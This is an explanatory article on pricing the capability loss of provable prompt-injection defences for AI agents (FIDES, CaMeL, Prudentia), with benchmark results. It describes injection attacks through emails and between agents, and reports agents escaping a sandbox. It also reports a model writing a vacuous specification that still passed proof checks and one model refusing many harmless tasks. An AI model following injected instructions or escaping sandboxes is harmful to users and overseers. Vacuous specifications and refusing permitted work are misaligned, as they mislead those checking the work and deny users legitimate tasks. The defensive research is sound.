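# How AI developers can price the capability cost of provable safety guarantees

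## What a provable safety guarantee is and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine or a mailbox, which it uses to carry out tasks. A developer might build two versions of an agent for office email that can read messages, search old ones and send new ones. One version has no restrictions. The other follows a rule that provably prevents it from sending private data to strangers, but the rule also blocks some ordinary requests, so this version finishes fewer of its users' tasks. To decide which version to sell, the developer has to weigh the value of the lost tasks against the harm from the leaks that the rule prevents.

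A provable guarantee is a mathematical or deterministic assurance that a stated property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. For the email agent, the property might be that no message carries data from the mailbox to a person without the right to read it. If the assumptions are true, the property holds for every input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an assumption fails, the developer has no assurance. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, which here includes the code that checks outgoing messages and the records of who may read what.

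Most protections now in use, such as safety training and classifiers that screen incoming text, are probabilistic safeguards, which make harm less likely but don't rule it out. Developers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate can still be a poor defence against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63%. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites experiments in which attacks adapted to the defence they faced got past twelve recent defences. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own products, prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but adds that they may not be possible in all cases. For example, nobody yet knows how to detect a malicious instruction deterministically.

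### Prompt injection

The main threat to the email agent comes from the messages it reads. They can contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads and may follow. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign analysed by the security firm Barracuda. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text that could lead the AI assistant summarising the inbox to present the message as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false priority action changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

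David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traced the weakness to the way language models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers could fix that because a database engine can keep commands apart from data. A language model receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in that process separates commands from data. David C thinks there is a good chance the weakness will never be fully fixed, and he advises designers to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. He also passes on a simple rule that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The person behind one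 such proposal acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

### Two models in place of one

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) had already proposed a less drastic design, with two language models and an ordinary program between them. The planning model sees only trusted instructions, mainly the user's, and can request tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. The program, which Willison calls the controller, keeps untrusted text in numbered variables.

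Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planning model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores the text as variable 1. The planning model then requests a summary of variable 1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as variable 2 and reports only that the summary is ready. Finally, the planning model sends the controller a command to display variable 2. The planning model never reads the sender's text, so a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox cannot reach the one model that could request the forwarding. Willison allows one exception. The controller may pass an answer to the planning model after checking that it belongs to a fixed list of categories.

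Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, judge that an email assistant loses little capability under this design for most uses, since it should not be taking new instructions from incoming mail anyway. They also point out that an attacker can still fool the quarantined model. If that model drafts a reply, the draft may contain private data in non-printing characters, or a fresh injection aimed at a colleague's assistant, because the split protects only the choice of actions and not their content.

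### One email, followed through the system

Information-flow control deals with the content. It labels data by trust and secrecy, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep memory between requests, describes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from unauthorised destinations, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such labels with the two-model design in a Microsoft system named FIDES.

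Their motivating example is a user who asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an order to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. With FIDES, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. The user's request enters with the label "trusted". The planning model reads it and requests the emails.
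2. The mail tool attaches two labels to each email body. The integrity label is "untrusted", because an outsider may have written the text. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read it, here the sender and the recipients.
3. Ordinary code compares these labels with those of the text that the planning model has already seen. The emails are less trusted, so the code puts them in variables and shows the planning model only the variable names.
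4. The quarantined model writes the summary, which inherits the most restrictive combination of labels. It is untrusted if any of the emails was, and its permitted readers are those who could read all of them: for three emails, S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.
5. The planning model requests a send, with the manager as recipient and the summary's variable as the text. Before the tool runs, a policy engine makes two checks. Did the decision to send, and the choice of recipient, rest on trusted text alone? Is every recipient a member of S?

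The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which may write a false or empty summary but cannot send anything. If the planning model had read the emails, everything it did afterwards would have counted as untrusted, and the integrity check would have blocked both the message to the attacker and the honest message to the manager. Separating the models therefore allows some tasks that labels alone would have blocked.

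It does not recover all of them. If one of the emails was not sent to the manager, she is outside S, and the confidentiality check blocks a message that the user plainly asked for. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is presumably intentional, so the developer could keep only the integrity check. The task then succeeds, but the guarantee is weaker. Untrusted text still cannot make the decision to send data, but the data may reach someone outside S.

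Tasks are harder still when the next step depends on an email's content, such as creating a calendar event if somebody has asked for a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question and show the answer to the planning model. An attacker can still flip that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, and Costa and colleagues accept the risk. Other tasks fail by design. The policy forbids letting untrusted text determine a consequential action, so an agent cannot open a file and make whatever payment the file specifies.

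Restrictive labels also accumulate over a long job, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it on more than 9,000 abstract tasks shared among several agents. The simulation used no language model, and its proxy for lost usefulness was the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under a high-secrecy label. Directly linking agents that exchange data slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but neither stopped it, even in the best layout. The remaining remedy is declassification, a controlled way of relaxing labels, and any rule for doing that becomes part of the trusted base.

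That base is already larger than it looks. In FIDES it includes the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the labels themselves. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental, opt-in feature for developers. It warns that a tool counts as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Dongol's machine-checked proofs assume, among other things, that the model reaches its tools only through the monitor (the program that allows or denies each call) and that outsiders cannot write to sources marked as trusted. A calendar marked as trusted would violate the second assumption if it accepted invitations from strangers.

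### A wider ambition

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), calls for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world at large, a broader aim than stopping one kind of leak. The approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

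The email agent is a very small case of this scheme. Its world model needs little more than messages, labels and tool calls, and its specification is the rule about permitted readers. A specification such as "never take an action that harms a person" needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and a world model good enough to predict consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formal proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, though it expects progress in automated theorem proving to help. It also uses "guarantee" more broadly than the definition above, to include a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

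The case for provable guarantees is that testing finds only the failures that testers happen to hit. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems without them. That is a conjecture about future research, and it doesn't give developers a current figure for the capability cost.

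### The forms that the cost takes

Capability cost is what a system loses in completed tasks, features, speed or running cost because a safeguard is in place. A security proof will not reveal it. Dongol judges an agent against a reference agent under the same monitor, so an ability that the monitor removes disappears from both, and a monitor that denies every call passes the test. The developer has to look for the loss separately, in several places:

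- Failed tasks. The usual measure is the task completion rate, the share of test tasks that an agent finishes correctly. In one set of office tasks, label checks cut the rate of a plain one-model agent from 75% to 37%, as Costa and colleagues found with GPT-4o, by now an old model.
- Missing features. If the agent loses its sending tool as soon as it reads an untrusted email, it can summarise mail but can no longer reply to it. Willison would also bar links and images that point to unapproved sites, because their addresses can carry stolen data.
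- Tokens. The quarantined model is a second model to pay for, although Microsoft notes that hiding long untrusted texts saves tokens in the main one.
- Delay. The checks run at every tool call, and the planning model may have to wait for the quarantined one.
- Engineering work. Somebody must label each data source and write a policy for each tool. Willison worried most about this item, since one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planning model wastes the rest of the effort.
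- Human approvals. A system can ask the user about a blocked action instead of refusing it. The approval load is the number of times a person must approve an agent's action across a set of tasks. Willison expects people to click "OK" as fast as they can once it grows, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that reviewing an email by voice is much harder than on a desktop screen.

The broader safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost of building or running a safe system instead of the cheapest unsafe one, including engineering work done before the system has customers.

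### Who decides

Public documents give only hints about who in a company weighs these tradeoffs. Microsoft's announcement leaves the choice to the developer of each application. It recommends FIDES where an agent reads content from outside sources and has tools that can send, spend or write, and advises against it where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. Separate Microsoft guidance calls for risk evaluations during user-experience design, prompt engineering and system architecture, which suggests that designers and engineers both have a say. David C addresses "those owning the risk", presumably the managers who answer for a breach. One can only infer that product, security and engineering staff share the decision and that somebody senior accepts the remaining risk. Developers publish designs and benchmark scores, but they seldom publish which tasks they agreed to give up, what they thought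 those tasks were worth or who signed off.

A developer deciding whether to adopt a provable safety guarantee can first write down what it covers, measure the capability lost against a fair baseline, and convert that loss into a price per task. The developer can then compare the price with the harm prevented and limit the guarantee to actions where failure would do serious harm. The last step is to estimate whether users will leave the guarantee on, how its cost is likely to change, and what competitors will do without it.

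## Write down what the guarantee covers

Suppose two suppliers each sell an email agent they call provably secure. One agent fails five extra tasks in a hundred, and the other fails ten. A buyer can't compare the two agents without knowing what each supplier has proved. The first may only stop untrusted text from triggering a message, while the second may also check that every recipient is allowed to read it.

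A guarantee can leave an agent's capabilities intact because it forbids nothing. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) had language models write formal specifications for two small agent programs, and verified them with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The specification template for one agent had no field for the sensitive actions that the agent could take. In a variant where the language model could read the agent's code, the model left the closest available field blank. The safety rule then applied only to items in an empty list, so it was true whatever the agent did. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three extra quality checks.

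A long record of failed attacks can't replace a specification. One working exploit proves that an exploit exists, but the claim that none exists covers more inputs than any list of tests. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that any computable search with a limited budget, however good, will find nothing on infinitely many programs that do have exploits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities. A proof can cover every input, but it moves the remaining risk elsewhere, for example to a possible mismatch between the formal model and the deployed system, so the developer needs to record where that risk now lies.

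### Five entries, filled in for FIDES

The table shows such a record for FIDES, the Microsoft planner that labels data and checks each tool call. The answers come from the threat model and proofs of Costa and colleagues.

| Entry | What the developer writes | Entry for FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The exact statement that holds, and the system it holds for | For one agent: untrusted text does not decide consequential tool calls, and no call directly passes data to people without the right to read it |
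| Assumptions | Facts about the surroundings that the proof takes for granted | The user is honest, outsiders cannot see the exchanges with the model, and the labels are accurate |
| Attacker | What the adversary can change and observe | Someone who can alter the untrusted data that tools fetch, and can see the effects of some tool calls |
| Trusted base | The components that must be correct | The language models, system messages, tool descriptions, labelling code and policy engine |
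| Harms left out | Damage that can occur while the property holds | Model mistakes, misleading summaries, and leaks through timing, packet length or the agent's choice of actions |

Strictly speaking, the trusted base includes the assumptions too, but separate rows are useful because different people have to check them. Engineers can test the policy engine, but only whoever runs the mail system knows who can write to a shared calendar. The property row should also list any exceptions, such as letting the planning model see yes-or-no answers drawn from untrusted email.

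The word "directly" in the property row reflects a limit of the proof. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which requires that if only the secrets change, the same steps leave the same public data behind. Formally, let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect on that data of the particular steps the agent took. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on everything public.

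Because the definition holds the agent's steps fixed, it does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. An outsider who can see that the agent used its calendar tool may infer that a confidential email asked for a meeting. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, since it would in effect bar the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used a tool that may read secrets. They accepted a weaker guarantee to keep more of the agent's abilities.

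The model can still make mistakes because the policy engine checks where text came from, not whether a decision is sensible. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model, GPT-4o, judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. Amounts and dates were labeled trusted, so the change broke no rule. An innocent large payment could have led to the same result.

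Accurate labels are the assumption most likely to fail in practice. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. But Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks target, and a company labelling its own systems has no list of the fields attackers will use. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works with correct labels, but not that developers will label correctly.

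The attacker row can differ just as much between products. Moon and Varshney don't trust the language model. Their proof covers every action that any model could request through a fixed interface, so it would hold even if the model were trying to cause harm. The tradeoff is that the property is simple: the agent reads files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. A developer worried about hostile emails and one worried about a hostile model might reasonably choose different guarantees.

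### Secure agents can form an insecure system

The FIDES entry covers one agent, but many companies now build systems in which an orchestrating agent hands parts of a job to specialised ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system is secure if each of its agents is secure. They studied CaMeL, which is related to FIDES. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a complete program before it can see any untrusted data, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

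They examined a property called control-flow integrity. An agent or system has this property if it always stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. Untrusted data can select among branches already in the plan but cannot add new ones.

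Each CaMeL agent has this property on its own. But when one agent calls another, the second treats the first as its user and trusts the whole message. If the first agent has copied text from a database into that message, the second agent's planning model reads the text as part of its instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent can call those below it. The proof assumes that users can make two ordinary kinds of request. One makes an agent call a given tool and return the result. The other makes it call one tool and then use the result in a second call, either to another tool or to the same one. Calling another agent counts as calling a tool. Now take any tree of two or more agents in which some agent A has a tool that returns untrusted data:

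1. If there is an agent B below A, some request makes A call the tool and then send B an instruction that depends on the result. B's plan now depends on untrusted data.
2. If there is no agent below A, there must be an agent P above it. Some request makes P ask A for the tool's result, and then send A a second instruction that depends on it. A's second plan now depends on untrusted data.

Either way, every agent has control-flow integrity but the system as a whole does not. The theorem shows that at least one request is vulnerable, not that most are. Across five models, test attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time against unprotected systems and 0.2% of the time against systems of individually protected agents. In every one of the remaining successes, untrusted text passed from one agent to another as an instruction. A rate of 0.2% would be very good for a probabilistic safeguard,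 but it falls short of a guarantee.

The repair gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data as variables that keep the record of their origin, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads them. Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted text. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan produces one trusted plan for the whole system.

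No test attack succeeded with this repair, but it further reduced the number of tasks completed. The guarantee does not cover agents that talk as equals or share memory. The interpreter can also miss cases where an untrusted condition determined a value, so the current code may fail to enforce the rule that the proof relies on. FIDES also treats user messages as trusted by default, so a chain of FIDES agents would presumably need a similar repair.

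### Proofs about the physical world

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI programme doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to support its guarantees.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software verification would leave the other 80%.

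He thinks biology is further out of reach. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a customer would have to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality.

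In *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the original proposal, accepts that every such guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be true but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the temperature. To rule out a dangerous virus, one could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell, which is far less work than simulating a body. Ammann notes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, so using the simpler model would itself give up some capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound simplified models of physical laws as a research goal, but describes them as still hard to construct.

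Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, also denied that the proposal relies on a zero failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The formula would be useful in the assumptions row if anyone could justify a value for ε.

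Ammann would also add a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds responded that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. This seems too strong, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if something checks those assumptions. The University of York (2026) makes the same point about autonomous systems, which must detect when poor visibility or road conditions violate their assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds also called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project, a challenge that is harder to answer with argument alone.

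AI has since become much better at producing proofs. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with versions for the proof checker Lean. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proving and saw the main difficulty in models and specifications, where progress is less clear. In a case study in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether the models had the right meaning remained unresolved.

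The two sides disagree less about what to build now. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, and Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants. Omohundro, another proponent, says the much-criticised proposal for DNA synthesis machines meant only that a machine should check each sequence against an approved list. A developer could specify that check and estimate how much capability it would take away. The property for the email agent should likewise cover only what happens up to the tool call, and the developer should list harms from what people do after reading a message as excluded.

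### Signs of an oversold guarantee

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when the question is feasibility, and about current or near-future AI in general when the question is importance. The seller of an agent can make the same switch by proving something about tool calls and advertising "safe AI". A buyer can look for several other warning signs:

- The supplier offers a test score in place of a proof. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks succeeded against unprotected agents running on GPT-5.5. They warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since a large red-teaming competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it covered.
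- The trusted base contains a classifier. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted once a prompt-injection detector has cleared it, and they caution against diluting the guarantee in this way. After such a step, the guarantee is no more reliable than the detector.
- The agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a command line. Moon and Varshney note that their guarantee then shrinks to whatever that tool allows.
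- The supplier has never tried to make the proof fail. Moon and Varshney inserted deliberate errors and required Dafny to reject the results. Their blank field got through anyway, so this test is necessary but not sufficient.
- The supplier decides after an attack whether it counts. AgentDojo scored three attacks on FIDES as successful even with its checks on, and Costa and colleagues reduced the number to zero after reviewing them by hand. They explain such differences partly by actions that the policy allowed and by attacks that only altered text. Those are reasonable exclusions, but a buyer should see them in writing before the test.

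## Measure the loss of capability against a fair baseline

Once a developer has decided what the guarantee covers, they can build the email agent with and without it and compare how many tasks each version finishes. The difference depends heavily on what the version without the guarantee is allowed to do. In one set of tests on GPT-5, the FIDES agent, working alone, had a task completion rate 15 percentage points lower than an ordinary agent with a person on hand to approve its actions, but 22 points higher than the same ordinary agent working alone.

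### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or adaptations of it. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite (40 tasks), a Slack workspace (21), a travel agency (20) and an online bank (16). A typical travel task is to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London for a given date. The agent uses tools to read and change the simulated data, and a task can take up to 18 tool calls. When the agent stops, a short program checks its answer and the changes to the data to determine whether it solved the task. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

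Running the tasks without attacks gives the task completion rate, which a developer needs to measure the loss of capability in normal use. Running them with injections planted in the data gives the attack success rate and the completion rate under attack. The completion rate under attack is harder to interpret because an injection can make a task impossible for any agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has overwritten the bill.

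The scoring has flaws even without attacks. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that could pass untrusted data around but never read it, and it still got credit for some tasks that require reading that data. In one, the user asks for the price of a New Year's gift, and the agent guessed correctly because the account showed only one payment on 1 January. In a few other tasks, the right outcome is to do nothing, so an agent passes if it gives up.

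### Separating the mechanism from the policy

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a plain one-model agent with the policy checks off and then on, five times each. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks, averaged over the four environments.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Off | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Plain | On | 41.9 | 44.4 |
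| FIDES | On | 50.0 | 60.8 |

The reported 6.3% loss from the FIDES mechanism is the gap, in percentage points, between the FIDES agent and the basic agent when both run on o1 with the checks off. It measures only the difficulty of working with hidden variables and a quarantined model. With GPT-4o, the same gap was 23.7 points. A customer who switches from the unguarded product to the guaranteed one loses more, because the checks are then on. The full drop was about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o.

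With the stronger model, the loss from the mechanism fell, but the loss from the policy rose from about 11 points to 17. This is probably because o1 completed more tasks by reading untrusted text and then acting, which the policy forbids.

The average also gives the 16 banking tasks as much weight as the 40 office tasks. If every task counts equally, the mechanism lowers the score with o1 by about 3 points instead of 6, and the full drop is about 19 points. On the office tasks alone, FIDES with its checks off scored 77.5%, compared with 70% for the plain agent. That comparison is more relevant than the average to a developer of an email agent.

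When both agents had to obey the policy, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. Travel was the exception. With GPT-4o, the plain agent completed 73% of the travel tasks under the policy, against 41% for FIDES. The plain agent lost little capability on these tasks because the policy allows many travel actions after the agent has read untrusted text, provided that nothing confidential leaks. For a product of that kind, adding label checks to an ordinary agent might provide the guarantee with less loss of capability.

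Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by whether the planning model must see untrusted data to choose its next step. By their percentages, 77 tasks don't require this and 20 do. A flawless model should be able to finish all 77 under the policy, or 79% of the total. The other 20 are mostly banking and Slack tasks, and only 5% of the office tasks are in this group. Yet with o1, FIDES scored 13 points lower on the office tasks when the checks were on. Much of that loss was probably avoidable, because the agent was reading untrusted text when it didn't need to.

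### Give both agents the same number of approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026), by a team that includes several of the designers of FIDES, addresses both that problem and the comparison itself. It objects that the usual test compares a guaranteed agent that gets no human help with an unguarded one that in effect gets unlimited help. The guaranteed agent fails a task as soon as the policy blocks a necessary action. The unguarded agent may take any action, although in products such as GitHub Copilot a person has to approve each consequential one.

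Their alternative is the completion rate under at most k approvals. Suppose that an agent attempts n tasks, and let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that need a person's approval. Then:

TCR@k = (number of tasks i completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

With k = 0 the agent works alone, and with no limit on k the formula gives the ordinary completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo. Basic is a plain agent that needs approval for every consequential action. Basic-IFC is the same agent with labels, and needs approval only when an action fails the policy check. FIDES follows the same rule but also hides untrusted text. Prudentia is their new design, built on FIDES. These are the completion rates with GPT-5, in percent, and the approval load, which they count over completed tasks only:

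| Agent | No approvals | At most 1 | At most 2 | No limit | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 52.0 |
| Basic-IFC | 43.4 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 78.9 | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 7.3 |

FIDES is ahead of Basic in every column when both agents have the same limit, although the usual comparison shows a loss for FIDES (57.1% against 72.3%). Prudentia without any approvals matches Basic with unlimited approvals. Basic needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, and Prudentia needed one for every eleven.

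Prudentia gives its planning model the labels and the policy, whereas FIDES does not. Before reading a hidden variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse data, which means vouching that the data is safe. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential action. An agent that reads the email without asking for an endorsement then needs ten approvals, whereas an agent that asks first needs only one. That one decision carries more risk, because if the user endorses an email and overlooks an injection in it, the agent will treat the injected text as trusted.

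Weaker models could not use Prudentia's design well. With GPT-4o and no approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks, FIDES 50.3% and Basic-IFC 28.0%. Basic-IFC led both once each agent could use one approval per task, and with unlimited approvals it completed 72.2%, against 61.4% for Prudentia and 56.3% for FIDES. Prudentia also used more computing, with an average GPT-4o task costing about 4.7 cents, compared with 2.2 cents for FIDES and 0.7 cents for Basic-IFC, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the expense.

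The GPT-5 table also needs to be read with care, because no person approved anything in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would accept the harmless ones and catch every attack. This assumption probably overstates Basic's results the most, since Basic asks for approval most often and so depends most on careful approvals.

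The agents also had different instructions. Basic used AgentDojo's short standard prompt, while FIDES used a much longer one that its designers had tuned on the office tasks with GPT-4o. Some of FIDES's lead with unlimited approvals may come from this tuning, because hiding text has no obvious benefit when there is no attack.

Whether the usual comparison is a mistake depends on what the developer would otherwise sell. If the current email agent asks before each message it sends, the developer should allow both versions the same number of approvals. If it already sends messages without asking, its users will experience the whole drop from 72.3% to 57.1%, and avoiding approvals won't compensate them because they never had to give any. Giving up capability for security is a reasonable trade to consider, but the developer should record the drop as a loss.

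### The WASP browser test

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Basic and Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser. It uses simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for sharing code. The user asks the agent to comment on or upvote a post, and an attacker has planted instructions in the page. The 84 cases cover every combination of 21 attacker goals, the two user tasks and two styles of injection.

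Across four models, the attacks diverted Basic in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, but never diverted Prudentia. Basic needed between one and four approvals per case on average, and Prudentia needed none. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as Basic in all eight combinations of model and site. With o4-mini on Reddit, for example, Prudentia completed 64% of the tasks and Basic completed 36%.

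The result shows that an agent with a guarantee can complete more tasks than one without when attacks are common, because the injected text often confused Basic and Prudentia's planning model never received it. But the test conditions strongly favor Prudentia, since every WASP case contains an attack and neither user task requires the agent to read untrusted text before acting. A developer whose users ask for comments and upvotes can expect no loss of capability, but the test is weak evidence about browsing in general.

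### CaMeL on older and newer models

Peters-Gill and colleagues used five models and two sets of tasks to measure how much capability agents lose with CaMeL, whose planning model has to write its whole program before reading any untrusted data. AssetOpsBench covers industrial maintenance, with tasks such as listing the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. An orchestrating agent divides the work among four specialist agents, and a language model grades the result against the expected answer. MultiAgentDojo consists of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with the tools divided among several agents. Each entry below gives the completion rate without CaMeL, then with CaMeL in each agent, then with the multi-agent version that closes the gap between agents.

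| Model | AssetOpsBench (%) | MultiAgentDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 → 67.0 → 67.9 | 69.1 → 53.6 → 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 → 82.1 → 79.5 | 86.6 → 73.2 → 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 → 64.3 → 48.2 | 78.4 → 38.1 → 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 → 55.4 → 50.9 | 76.3 → 42.3 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 → 20.5 → 26.8 | 27.8 → 13.4 → 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across the five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The multi-agent version lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. On MultiAgentDojo, the further drop averaged nearly 9 points.

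Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on where data may go, so the losses come from the mechanism alone. In the FIDES tests with o1, most of the loss came from the policy, so a company that added confidentiality rules to CaMeL might see larger losses than these. It would also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle results it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL did not perform reasonably without such descriptions.

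Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for an extra step becomes clear only after a tool returns its result. An ordinary agent can then add the step, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its plan allowed for it.

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it refused them because it associates the benchmark with attacks, so they also report its results on the other 45 tasks. On those, the capability loss from CaMeL is 6.7 points, compared with 15.5 on all 97.

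The smaller figure may understate the loss of capability. Fable 5 completed 67 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused all 52 of the excluded tasks in that setting. Presumably the 52 include every task that it refused in at least one setting. The published rates imply that it completed 26 of them without CaMeL and 14 with it. If CaMeL's unusual instructions caused some of the refusals, those refusals are part of the loss, but the smaller figure excludes them.

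### Stronger models usually lose less

In all three studies, the loss was smaller with newer models. The loss from the FIDES mechanism was 24 points with GPT-4o and 6 with o1. The gap between Prudentia working alone and Basic with unlimited approvals was 30 points with GPT-4o, 11 with o4-mini and zero with GPT-5. On MultiAgentDojo, the loss from CaMeL was 40 points with GPT-4.1 and 13 with GPT-5.5.

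The trend isn't smooth, though. On AssetOpsBench, Fable 5 lost slightly more than GPT-4.1, and Flash-Lite's 44-point loss accounts for much of the five-model average. A loss in points can also look deceptively small when a model starts from a low rate. Flash-Lite lost only 14 points on MultiAgentDojo, but that was half its starting rate.

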